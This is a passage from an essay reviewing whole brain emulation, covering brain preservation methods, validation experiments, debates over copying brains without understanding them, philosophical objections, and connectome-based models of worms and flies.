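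A failure would be harder to interpret. The preservative might have destroyed the memory, the software might have traced the neurons wrongly, or the memory might lie in molecules that the microscope does not show. A simpler experiment, called memory decoding, would help to separate these explanations. Researchers would try to tell from the scans alone which odour each fly had learned to avoid. If they could, the memory must have survived the preservation, and the fault would lie in the model. If the emulation succeeded, they could present the odour repeatedly without the shock and check whether the emulation loses its fear as quickly as a living fly does, which would test whether the model learns correctly as well as whether it remembers.

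No emulation has passed such a test, since nobody has a validated emulation of any animal. The Harvard zebrafish project comes closest in design, but it records a fish's responses to visual stimuli, not a trained memory. Scanning is also slow. At the pace of the recent male fly scan, seven electron microscopes would take thirty years to image thirty flies, so early attempts will probably image only the mushroom body, the brain region where flies store memories of odours.

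*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 22 people who work on biostasis, the long-term preservation of human beings in the hope of reviving them. Of the 21 who gave a standard answer, 17 agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths. But one respondent would be convinced that preservation works only after experiments in mammals linked preserved connections to preserved memories.

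### Living tissue from operations and from the dead

Side experiments on human neurons need living human tissue, and most of it comes from surgery. Surgeons sometimes remove cortex only to reach a tumour or the source of a patient's seizures. A laboratory can keep thin slices of this cortex alive, inject current into single neurons, record how they fire, and then image the same cells. This provides the paired data on shape and function that Hayworth's argument requires. The cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have reconstructed also came from epilepsy surgery.

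However, Alexander German, a neurologist in Erlangen, told Nautilus (*Can the Brain Survive Cryonic Sleep?*) that surgical tissue is rarely available and has to stay fresh. For electron microscopy, researchers should ideally begin fixing it within a few minutes, according to *Digging Deep into Alzheimer Disease*, a review of microscopy research on the disease. The tissue also comes from ill people, and surgeons seldom remove any from the brainstem or other deep regions.

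German's own work may help with storage. His team vitrified slices of mouse brain by adding antifreeze chemicals and cooling them so fast that the water turned to glass instead of ice. After warming, the neurons became active again by themselves. If human slices also recovered, hospitals could store surgical tissue and send it to laboratories. The result also supports the idea that a brain's structure is enough to restart its activity, because all molecular movement had stopped while the slices were vitrified. But the team used no chemical fixative, so the surviving structure included molecules in their working state, which an electron microscope does not reveal.

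Tissue from the dead could fill some of the gaps. In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019) pumped a warm, oxygen-carrying blood substitute through the brains of pigs killed for food, starting four hours after death and continuing for six hours. The brains consumed oxygen and glucose, their blood vessels responded to a drug, and their immune cells reacted to a bacterial toxin. Neurons in slices then cut from the hippocampus still fired. They had an average resting voltage of −71 millivolts and a firing threshold of −48 millivolts, the kind of measurements a modeller needs for every type of cell.

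Electrodes on the surface of the intact brains detected no organised activity at any time, perhaps partly because the blood substitute contained drugs that block neural activity. The team did not want the brains to regain awareness, and had anaesthetics and cooling ready in case signals appeared. Researchers can therefore use a brain in this condition to measure individual cells, but not to record the whole network and check an emulation against the recording.

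Vrselja and colleagues note that other scientists had already recorded from slices of human brain taken hours after death. Bexorg, which Vrselja co-founded, has since used his technique on donated human brains for drug research. Anatomists who need only structure can pump fixative through a donor's carotid arteries. *Ex vivo, in situ perfusion protocol for human brain fixation* describes this method, which yields tissue good enough for electron microscopy.

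### Preserving a whole brain

If scanning a brain has to wait decades for the necessary neuroscience, the brain must be kept from decaying. Freezing forms ice crystals, which tear cells apart. Cryonics companies, which store dead clients at very low temperatures, replace much of the brain's water with antifreeze, but the antifreeze draws water out of the cells. In an abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, researchers report that rabbit brains treated this way showed no ice damage but shrank enough to obscure their anatomical detail.

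Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation avoids most of the shrinkage by fixing the brain first. The operator flushes out the blood and pumps in glutaraldehyde, which links proteins together and holds the tissue in place. The operator can then add the antifreeze over several hours before cooling the brain to about −130°C, when it turns to glass. No one can bring a brain back to life after this, so the method makes sense only for someone who expects to be scanned or repaired by means that do not yet exist.

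The method won both of the Brain Preservation Foundation's prizes, one for a small mammal and one for a large one. Its developer, who later founded the company Nectome, describes the judging in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*. Hayworth watched the preservation of a rabbit and a pig over three days and sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers whenever he left them. He then cut and imaged the samples himself at resolutions of 8 and 16 nanometres. He and Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist at Princeton, followed neurons through the images and judged them traceable, meaning that an expert could follow each synapse back to the neurons it joins.

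Hayworth had a personal stake as a judge, because he has said he would like a high-quality preservation for himself. But he has rejected a good deal of evidence, including everything cryonics companies had submitted by 2015, and the foundation published its images for anyone to check.

Nobody can image a whole mammal's brain at this resolution, so Hayworth examined samples from randomly chosen places. If n random samples all turn out well, up to about 3/n of the brain could still be damaged, at 95 per cent confidence. With thirty samples, that is a tenth of the brain. Light microscopy covers larger areas and can rule out gross failures, but it cannot show whether every axon is traceable.

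Like all electron micrographs, the images lack activity and most molecules. They also show tissue that fixation has altered. Korogod, Petersen and Knott (2015), in *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation*, compared chemically fixed mouse cortex with cortex frozen rapidly under high pressure. In the fixed tissue, the spaces between cells had shrunk, and fewer packets of neurotransmitter were docked at the synapse, ready for release. The number of docked packets helps determine how strongly a synapse acts. Side experiments can correct for the distortion if fixation always causes the same one, but if it varies from brain to brain, it adds to e.

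In the survey by McKenzie and colleagues, 17 of 21 respondents said traceable connections in enough samples would make them at least 95 per cent confident that the brain's essential information had survived. The other four said no indirect measure could make them that confident. The respondents work on preservation, so neuroscientists in general might well be less confident.

### From pigs to people

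Laws on human experiments and assisted death have shaped how anyone can use the method. Nectome first proposed to connect dying patients to life support, anaesthetise them and pump in the chemicals while they were still alive, as Fortune's *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome* (2018) reported. Nectome has since spent years adapting the procedure to begin after legal death. Under its current plan, a terminally ill person in Oregon would take drugs prescribed under the state's assisted-dying law, and the team would start as soon as a doctor declared death.

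The team has only minutes to begin preservation after blood flow stops. Nectome's founder puts the limit at twelve minutes, based on the company's work in rats, and surgeons have connected the pumps to a pig in four and a half minutes. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig to People* (2026) gives the limit in the company's preprint as about 14 minutes, with clear cellular breakdown when the procedure began closer to 18. Biostasis practitioners in the survey expected synapses to remain traceable for much longer, with most estimates between three hours and five days. But they were told to assume prompt cooling and ideal future imaging, and to ignore the difficulty of getting chemicals into the vessels of a dead brain.

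Nectome's founder has described one outside test of the new procedure. Andrew Critch, who was considering the company for funding, watched the team preserve a rat brain five minutes after its heart stopped. He picked eight slices with a random number generator and had a laboratory at Berkeley image them. After consulting several neuroscientists, he judged the brain traceable. By the reasoning above, as much as 31 per cent of the brain could still be damaged even if all eight slices were good.

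The results in people are much worse than in pigs. The best whole human brain that the founder had preserved belonged to a man of 46 with motor neurone disease, who had chosen an assisted death and donated his body. The procedure began about 90 minutes after he died. Some regions received no preservative, and Hayworth thought that even the better ones were not traceable. A patient who dies within reach of a waiting team might do as well as the pigs, but that is a prediction. In May 2026, the company hoped to invite its first volunteers within months, and its pig study was still an unreviewed preprint. The company was already selling preservations. Harms, a customer who describes visiting the company in *Nectome*, reports an early price of $20,000 and severe uncertainty about whether the business will succeed.

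A slower method can handle brains that arrive days after death. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, took three fixed human brains from donors who had been dead for 46 to 117 hours and soaked them in antifreeze. CT scans showed that the antifreeze took about nine months to spread all the way through. The researchers used electron microscopy only on samples from dogs, so the work shows how to store a human brain but not whether its connections can still be traced.

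### Whether other brains can stand in for one person's

Even if preservation works perfectly and researchers have measured every type of neuron in mice, their estimates for a person's brain will still contain errors. How much these matter depends on whether they are independent. If a neuron receives 1,000 equally strong inputs at once and each estimate is off by 50 per cent at random, most of the errors cancel, and the total is off by about 1.6 per cent (0.5 divided by the square root of 1,000). But if every estimate is 20 per cent too high because human synapses differ from those of mice, the total is also 20 per cent too high. Errors can matter more in real neurons than in this example, because excitatory and inhibitory inputs nearly balance, so a small error in each can be large compared with the difference between them.

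Differences between species produce errors of the shared kind. In 2021, a team based at MIT compared the large pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the cortex in ten mammals. In nine of them, the strength of two important groups of ion channels increased regularly with the size of the neuron. In human neurons, the channels were much weaker than this pattern predicted. A modeller who had studied only the other nine species would have made these channels too strong in every human neuron of this type.

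Allen Institute researchers had found a similar mixture two years earlier when they compared gene activity in human and mouse cortex. They matched most human cell types to a mouse counterpart, but the matching cells differed in number, shape and gene activity, including the activity of serotonin receptor genes. The share of white matter, which consists mostly of long-distance axons, also differs between species. Vrselja and colleagues put it at 14 per cent in rodents, about 30 per cent in pigs and 50 per cent in humans.

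These findings count against relying on animals alone. They are a weaker objection to combining animals with donated tissue and preserved brains, because the MIT team discovered the human exception by recording from tissue that surgeons had removed. Donated tissue can therefore correct for differences between species, at least in the parts of the cortex where surgeons operate.

It cannot correct so easily for differences between people. The best measurements of such differences come from crabs, because researchers can find exactly the same neuron in every crab. David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Eve Marder reported in 2006 that three potassium currents in one such neuron varied two- to fourfold between animals. They also compared two neurons of another type within each crab and found that the pair resembled each other for some channels. This suggests that part of e belongs to the individual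 and affects many cells in the same direction. If so, that part will not average away.

Filling the gaps with the average for the cell type may not produce a working neuron. Marder and others showed in 2002, using computer models, that neurons with very different combinations of channels can fire in the same way, while a neuron with the average of those combinations fires differently. A modeller building a species-generic emulation can use any combination that works, but one emulating an individual needs the combination that person had, or evidence that the choice doesn't affect the person's memories and character.

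In the crabs, the strength of the current through two of the channels closely followed the amount of messenger RNA in the cell, so a scan that counted molecules might recover much of what a scan of shapes misses. Nectome's founder claims that a brain preserved with aldehydes and antifreeze keeps virtually all its proteins and nucleic acids. *Biostasis*, a 2024 research roadmap for the field, cautions that fixation preserves shape but alters the tissue's molecules. Supporters of the view therefore need to show that molecular labels still give accurate readings in such a brain, which they could test in animals by recording from neurons before preserving them.

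## The view that a copied brain cannot be made to work without understanding it

Suppose molecular labels do give accurate readings, and researchers have a complete scan of a preserved brain and a rule for every type of neuron in it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, expects that their model would still fail and that they would not know how to fix it (*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, 2023).

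Byrnes compares two routes to an emulation, both of which start with a human connectome and as much other data as possible. In the first, researchers measure how each type of neuron turns inputs into outputs, connect the neurons as the scan shows, and run the result. The program is a vast list of neurons with their properties and connections. In the second, reverse engineering, researchers first work out what each part of the brain does and how. The program then looks like machine-learning code, with variables named, for example, "prediction error", and the scan supplies what this particular person has learned. Byrnes is much more optimistic about reverse engineering. He would rather be wrong, because he thinks an emulation that nobody understood would be safer, for AI-related reasons covered in a later section.

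### The case for copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that researchers could emulate a brain using only a database of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. The right behaviour should then emerge, even if no one understands it. They call this assumption non-organicism. Similarly, a programmer who doesn't know why a chess program makes any particular move can still copy its machine code onto a processor that follows the same instructions.

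*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that a scan is useless without rules for how neurons compute. Both sides accept this, but they disagree about whether rules for single neurons and synapses are enough, and about how anyone would discover that a rule was missing.

The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason for optimism in a passage from *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes. The brain's main job is to process signals, so evolution should have kept the signal-carrying variables well isolated from everything else in the cell. Hanson points to artificial ears and eyes, which work without copying every detail of the originals. But a person with an artificial ear has a living brain that learns to interpret its crude signal, while an emulation would have no healthy brain to compensate for its faults.

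### What a model might leave out

When a mammal's young suckle, oxytocin neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of oxytocin into her blood, which makes her release milk. Physiologists could not explain what synchronised the cells, because neither synapses nor electrical junctions linked them. According to Gareth Leng, one of the scientists involved, the explanation took twenty years to build. In his 2008 computer model, the neurons release oxytocin and other chemicals that spread to neighbouring cells from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

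A connectome would show no connections between these neurons, so a model built from it might match recordings of every cell tested alone and still never produce a burst. Leng and his colleagues had the advantage of knowing which behaviour they were trying to reproduce.

Byrnes notes that someone who knows what the cells do can write a rule that produces a pulse every few minutes during suckling. He doesn't discuss the drawback that this rule reproduces the cells' output but not their internal activity. That part of the model would therefore be a simulation rather than an emulation, unless the chosen level of detail treats the whole cluster as one unit.

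Another example is that an animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new may avoid that food afterwards. Byrnes cites a 2015 paper by Adaikkan and Rosenblum on neurons in the insular cortex. A new taste starts two molecular processes in these neurons within 15 to 30 minutes. One ends after about 3 hours and the other after about 8. Nausea signals presumably interact with these processes to produce the aversion.

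An experimenter who assumes that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds will misread such a cell. Suppose the cell fires 10 spikes when the slow process is off and 20 when it is on, and the process is on in half the trials. The experimenter records an average of 15 spikes with a standard deviation of 5, and attributes the spread to noise. A model that picks 10 or 20 at random will match those figures exactly but never learn to avoid the food. This is a serious problem for the softer standard of success, which allows a model's errors to be as large as the brain's own noise, because the experimenter has mistaken the effect of a missing mechanism for noise.

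Neurons can also change their behaviour permanently by changing which genes are active in the nucleus. A few researchers think that much of memory depends on this. Byrnes instead accepts the usual view that learning mainly changes synapses, but he doubts that a model can ignore the nucleus altogether.

An ionotropic receptor immediately lets charged atoms through the cell membrane, which is easy to model. A metabotropic receptor starts a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell, which may alter the cell's learning rules, its gene activity or the chemicals it makes, over almost any length of time. To emulate a brain neuron by neuron, researchers would have to work out these chains by experiment in every type of neuron that has them.

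### Why a failed model would be hard to repair

Suppose an emulated person is confused and apathetic, and the model omits twenty mechanisms, any of which might be responsible. If restoring one helps only when certain others are also present, the modellers may have to try combinations, of which there are about a million (2²⁰). People who know what each part of the brain is for can test the parts separately and judge how much each omission matters.

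Sandberg raised a related worry in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online dialogue that prompted Byrnes's post. When a simulation behaves differently from the tissue, he said, researchers check the software, then the scan, then the biological data, and only then consider whether they have missed a whole kind of data. He feared that they might instead keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fitted well.

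Byrnes also doubts that studying neurons one type at a time is less work than studying what circuits do. The brain has many oddities, such as a junction in the thalamus that joins three neurons instead of two, one of which sends its output from a dendrite. He suspects that the brain has about as many kinds of part as functional components. He estimates a few thousand components at most, because only about 20,000 genes must specify them and also build the rest of the body. If he is right about both, his argument helps the case that a copied brain can be made to work without understanding it, since a catalogue of a few thousand kinds of part would be long but not hopeless.

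### Replies to Byrnes

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, proposed the plan discussed in the dialogue. He argued that a model can leave out most of the cell's chemistry. People react in a fraction of a second, so their neurons must respond faster still. Chemicals spread too slowly to carry such fast signals, except across the narrow gap at a synapse. A typical small molecule crosses a 20-nanometre gap in under a microsecond but needs roughly a quarter of an hour to diffuse a millimetre. Other fast signals must therefore be electrical, and in tissue a voltage difference can exist only across a membrane. A model would need the synapses, the membranes and the many proteins embedded in them, but not gene regulation.

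Commenters objected that the most valuable thinking takes minutes, hours or weeks and may require the brain to change. Dalrymple agreed that an emulation made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. One participant imagined uploading a mathematics olympiad gold medallist just before the exam, and guessed that the copy would still do well even if its synapses could not change. Byrnes had no firm opinion about the exam, but thought that such a copy could never master a new subject. Such a copy would also fall short of a species-generic emulation. The speed argument may therefore justify leaving slow mechanisms out of a model for a short test, but those mechanisms matter once a test lasts a day.

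Dalrymple's other proposal does more to answer Byrnes. Researchers would grow brain organoids, which are small clumps of human neurons, thin enough to record from every cell. After recording, they would slice and scan each organoid, build a model from the scan, and check whether it predicts the recording. They could test the model this way without knowing what the organoid is for. But an organoid has no particular function, so it would be hard to tell which errors matter. It would also lack most of the specialised circuits that Byrnes worries about.

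Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who attended the 2007 workshop, takes a position between the two sides. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation*, records him accepting non-organicism but complaining that the roadmap had neglected system identification. In system identification, researchers treat a piece of brain as a black box, choose which signals matter, and find a function that turns the inputs into the outputs. Koene's example was Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus, which uses Volterra series:

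y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(i) x(t − i) + Σ k₂(i, j) x(t − i) x(t − j) + …

In this equation, x is the input, y is the output, and researchers estimate the coefficients k from recordings. The sums run over past moments, and k₂ captures how pairs of earlier inputs combine. If the tissue's response depends on the last second, in steps of one millisecond, k₂ has about 500,000 separate values. If it depends on the last eight hours, as with the taste aversion, k₂ has more than 400 trillion. Researchers could replace nearly all of these with one slow variable, but they would first have to suspect that the slow process existed. Koene also asked whether understanding something might just mean having a good model of it, in which case he and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to.

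Another commenter proposed skipping the mechanisms. Researchers would fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors to record a mouse, then train an artificial neural network to control a virtual mouse until it behaved like the real one. Training would correct errors without anyone diagnosing them. But the result would be a simulation, and for a person, behaviour would also reveal too little about the brain. The commenter hoped to add scan data later, which might help with the missing information but would not make the network work like a brain.

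One reply is that Byrnes's objection also applies to reverse engineering, because a model built from researchers' understanding of what each part does may lack subtle behaviour that they never noticed. That seems right, so reverse-engineered models also need to be tested against recorded activity.

Byrnes still has the stronger argument about repair. Ila Fiete, an MIT neuroscientist, said in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that some early connectome models can infer what individual neurons do, but that they combine training with existing knowledge of the circuit. Nobody has that knowledge for most of the brain. Byrnes's evidence from *C. elegans* is weaker. Koene considered the worm a poor stand-in for larger brains because its neurons generally don't spike, and each is so specialised that the human equivalent of its 302 neurons would be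 302 brain regions.

He concludes only that, without understanding the brain, researchers are unlikely to build a working emulation or to know what is wrong with one that fails. He leaves open whether they could build one after reverse engineering the brain, and his examples do not address whether a person would survive the process.

### Mandelbaum on chemistry and consciousness

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, asks whether uploading a person's connectome would reproduce their intelligence, character and experience, and whether the result would be that person. He points to neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that can silence a whole circuit or make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts. Drugs can make people sleepy or excited, probably without altering the connectome.

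Mandelbaum, a philosopher, thinks this leaves a choice between two theories. The first, which he calls subneural functionalism, holds that the mind consists of functional relations between things smaller than neurons. If so, researchers would have to record much more, and might even need to copy the brain molecule by molecule, which he considers unfeasible. The second, a biological theory he associates with the philosopher Ned Block, holds that consciousness depends on the brain's particular biological machinery, so a computer might not be conscious whatever it calculated.

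Block's evidence includes an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue picks out one row after the letters vanish, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that people consciously see more than they can report, and therefore that consciousness cannot simply be information being available for report. Other researchers dispute this. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory, not that it is true.

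Mandelbaum's argument about chemistry works against a model that contains only a connectome, but level 6 of the roadmap's scale already includes neurotransmitters and is far less detailed than a molecule-by-molecule copy. He also thinks that subneural functionalism conflicts with non-organicism, but needing more data about the parts does not imply needing to understand the whole.

Mandelbaum also argues that uploads without feelings might have no desires, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. They might not have beliefs either, if part of what makes a state a belief is that it combines with desires to cause action. He suggests that such uploads would be giant calculators that nobody knew how to control.

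If the arguments about chemistry and motivation are right, researchers could not easily build a useful emulation. The biological theory leaves that possibility open, but implies that computing the right things would not be enough to make a model conscious. Mandelbaum is more tentative about whether a person would survive being copied, suggesting that a copy without their energy, calm or feelings would lack much of what makes them who they are.

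*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes simulating a process from duplicating it, which makes the biological theory easier to state. A computer simulation of a forest fire can track which trees are burning by changing numbers in a grid, but nothing gets hot. A duplicate would also need the relevant physical properties and causal processes, such as heat passing from tree to tree. An emulation on an ordinary computer stores a neuron's voltage as a number, so by this standard it does not duplicate the neuron. Analogue chips with electrical parts that behave like synapses might come closer.

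### Piccinini's three assumptions

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues that uploading can work only if people can build realistic computer simulations of human brains, those simulations have conscious minds like the originals', and the original minds survive in them. He considers the first two assumptions implausible and the third false.

Of these claims, only the one about building an emulation is a prediction about engineering. A project could build a working emulation that was unconscious, or one that was conscious but was not the person copied. Neuroscientists could still use either to study the brain, but someone who had paid for preservation in the hope of waking up would not have got what they paid for.

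### If a model passes every functional test

Suppose that a model of one person matches all the recordings its makers held back, reacts to stimulation as the brain did, learns at the right speed for months, and convinces the person's family. Piccinini would then be wrong to doubt that such a model can be built, and Byrnes's prediction would be wrong too if the makers had not understood the brain. Byrnes would still have a point about testing, because any real list of tests is finite and can miss behavior the testers don't know about. For example, testers who don't know that a taste leaves a trace for eight hours may never think to check whether feeling sick hours after a meal puts the emulated person off that food.

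Mandelbaum's worry about motivation would also be unfounded. If the model reproduces the neural activity that moves a person's muscles, it will get up and go to work whether or not it feels anything. Its behaviour would show everything a functional test can measure about motivation.

A model that behaved exactly like a conscious person would not refute the biological theory, which allows such a model to be unconscious. Hauskeller (2012), in *Some Philosophical Assumptions of Mind-Uploading*, similarly sees little reason to expect that an exact functional copy would have similar experiences, if it had any. Further functional tests could not settle whether the model was conscious, even if researchers could experiment on living brains without restriction, so this obstacle is different from the one that worries pessimists about human experiments.

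Passing the tests would not refute Piccinini's claim about survival either. If a harmless scanner existed, a person could walk out of the laboratory while the copy was running, and few people would think that the person had moved into the computer. Destroying the original would leave only the copy, but it is hard to see how that alone could make the copy the same person. Some philosophers reply that survival requires only the right memories and character. Asking the copy would not settle the question, since a faithful copy would sincerely claim to be the original whichever view was correct.

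## Whether a map of the wiring predicts what a brain does

Hayworth expects researchers to read most of a brain's function from a good enough scan, while Byrnes expects a model built that way to fail. Research on small animals since 2023 bears on this dispute. One team measured how signals spread through a living worm's nervous system and compared the result with the worm's wiring, and others used a fly's wiring to predict what its neurons do. The worm results are discouraging and the fly results are surprisingly good, partly because the teams tried to predict different things.

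### Stimulating a worm one neuron at a time

*C. elegans* was the natural place to start because biologists have had a map of its wiring for decades. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate single neurons in awake, immobilised worms and recorded how other neurons in the head responded. The worms carried genes for a protein that lets purple light activate a neuron, a second protein that glows when a neuron is active, and coloured markers that identify each cell. Every 30 seconds, the experimenters aimed a light pulse lasting 0.3 or 0.5 seconds at one neuron.

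The atlas combines recordings from 113 worms, each lasting up to 40 minutes. A recording of that length allows about 80 pulses, too few to map all 188 neurons in the head from a single worm. The combined data cover 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 per cent of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs (6 per cent), the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

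Because a pulse can reach a neuron through several others, the team built a model of the whole network rather than just comparing each response with the number of synapses between the two cells. They took the strength of each connection from the wiring maps, its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene activity, and its timing from common assumptions. They then stimulated each neuron in the model and compared the responses with those of the real worms.

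The wiring was of some use. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other, and pairs for which the model predicted a large response did tend to have larger ones. But the model could not predict the size of individual responses. The team scored it with

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average response every time)

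A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. This one scored below 0.

Wrong connection strengths or missing connections could explain the failure. To check the strengths, the team had a computer choose the best strength and sign for every known connection without adding new ones. The fit improved but remained poor. To look for missing connections, they repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation that impairs the release of neuropeptides and some other signalling chemicals. These chemicals can drift through the fluid between cells and act on neurons that have no synapse with the cell that released them. The mutants matched the wiring better than normal worms did, though still not well, so signals that a wiring map cannot show explain part of the discrepancy.

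A neuron called RID is a clear example. It has few outgoing connections, all weak, and the model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. They responded strongly in normal worms but weakly or not at all in the mutants. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way. Their signals were about as fast as those of other pairs, which counts against Dalrymple's argument that chemicals spread too slowly to matter except across a synapse. But a worm's head is tiny, and a small molecule can diffuse 20 micrometres in about a third of a second. Randi and colleagues suggest that this kind of signalling may suit small animals better than mammals.

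The low score may be misleading. The modified worms crawled at about 0.02 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their neurons may not have behaved normally. The model's assumptions about timing could also be wrong. But many pairs of neurons with a direct connection reliably failed to respond, and that part of the mismatch doesn't depend on any model.

The atlas predicted activity better than the wiring did. From each response in the atlas, the team calculated a curve describing how activity in the first neuron turns into activity in the second over time. They then used these curves to predict which neurons would be active together in different worms that nobody was stimulating. The wiring-based model did less well, and raw synapse counts did worst. Since the curves came from other worms, at least some functional knowledge carries over from one animal to another. That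 is easier in a species in which each neuron has an exact counterpart in every individual.

Modellers have begun to test their models against the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes stimulating simulated neurons one at a time to produce a map that can be compared with the measured one.

In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023), Gal Haspel and colleagues propose to work out how every neuron in the worm turns its inputs into outputs. They would use light to control and record neurons in large numbers of worms, pool the data, and fit a simulation to it with machine learning. They think pooling is reasonable because worms' nervous systems are so alike. The experiments would have to stimulate several neurons together, since stimulating one at a time does not reveal how inputs combine. The worm's 302 neurons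 form 45,451 pairs, and at one pulse every 30 seconds, testing each pair once would take 16 days. Testing every group of three would take more than four years. A team could divide those tests among many worms but could not run them all in one, so the plan would produce a species-generic emulation.

### Predicting which neurons make a fly feed

The most encouraging evidence comes from a model that leaves out nearly everything except the wiring. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain. Every neuron follows the same two equations:

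dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

Here vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i and gᵢ is the input it receives. Without input, the voltage returns to its resting value, V_rest, of −52 millivolts. T is 20 milliseconds and sets how quickly the voltage changes, while τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how quickly the input fades. When another neuron spikes, gᵢ changes after 1.8 milliseconds. It rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse from that neuron onto neuron i if the sender is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, neuron i spikes and resets.

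Suppose a neuron at rest receives one spike through 100 excitatory synapses. Its input jumps by 27.5 millivolts, or 0.275 per synapse, but fades so quickly that the voltage rises by only 4.3 millivolts, short of the 7 it needs to fire. About 162 synapses, or several spikes in quick succession, would make it fire. The modellers adjusted only the 0.275. They took the other constants from earlier work, mostly on flies, and determined whether each synapse excites or inhibits using software that predicts which transmitter each neuron releases.

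A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the modellers activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired every time. It fired in only 1 of 100 simulations after they shuffled the connection strengths, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

The team then predicted which of 106 types of neuron would make MN9 fire if activated alone, and tested every type in living flies with optogenetics. The model picked 11 types, and 10 of them lifted the proboscis. So did 4 of the 95 types it rejected. The model was therefore right about 95 per cent of the types, but predicting "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent, because most types have no effect on the proboscis. Finding 10 of the 14 types that worked is more impressive. Of all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91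 per cent agreed with experiments, or 84 per cent if this screen is excluded.

Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the fly's antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would excite it strongly, which would have been hard to tell by looking at the wiring map. Recordings from flies confirmed the prediction. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons cancelled the second group's effect.

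The model wrongly predicted that an inhibitory neuron called Phantom would have no effect on MN9. Phantom probably works by silencing another inhibitory neuron, but no neuron in the model fires without input, so there was nothing to silence. The model also missed the role of a neuron type called Usnea. When the team blocked a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off. This suggests that Usnea relies on neuropeptide signals, which also caused errors in the worm predictions.

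Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron would respond, and they doubted that the model's absolute firing rates were accurate. The worm team asked how strongly one neuron would respond to another, across thousands of pairs. A model can do well at the first task and badly at the second, so the two results are compatible. The fly tests used different flies from the one that was scanned, so they are evidence about flies in general and don't show whether the model resembles the scanned fly more than any other. The same is true of a March 2026 demonstration that connected a fly brain model to a virtual body, which a later section examines.

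A coarse test might also miss errors in the wiring. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), which models the brain of a fly larva, finds that the number and strength of each neuron's connections determine the network's overall response, while the exact wiring determines where particular inputs go and how activity is organised in the mushroom body. A model with partly wrong wiring might therefore produce a realistic overall level of activity but get the animal's memories of odours wrong.

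Wiring can also help experimenters decide what to stimulate. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests that small, largely independent groups of neurons account for most of the dynamics in a fly's brain, even though a short path joins almost any two of its neurons. If so, researchers could study the groups separately instead of testing every combination of neurons in the brain. The analysis assumes a model of the dynamics, though, and according to the paper, only perturbation experiments can establish how far signals really travel.

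### What happens when the modellers know what a circuit is for

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried to work out the properties of different types of neuron without recording from any of them. They used the wiring of 64 cell types in the part of the fly's brain that detects movement, and assumed that detecting movement is its job.

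The model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but only 734 unknown parameters. Neurons of the same type share a resting voltage and a response speed, and every synapse between the same two types has the same strength. Without the wiring, the modellers would have had to estimate more than a million parameters. They set the 734 parameters by training the network on film clips until it could estimate how things in the picture were moving.

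Researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the best ten with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more when light brightens and others when it dims. Experiments had already established which change produces the stronger response in 32 cell types, and the models' median prediction was correct for all of them. The models also correctly predicted that T4 neurons detect the direction in which bright edges move, and that T5 neurons do the same for dark edges.

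But the 50 versions did not all work in the same way, even though they had the same wiring and training. One subtype, T4c, responds to upward movement in real flies. In some versions it did the same, in others it preferred downward movement, and in a third group it had no preference. The average error on the film clips was 5.297 for the correct group and 5.316 for the reversed one, a difference of less than half a per cent. Someone judging the models by how well they detected movement could easily have chosen one in which T4c preferred the wrong direction.

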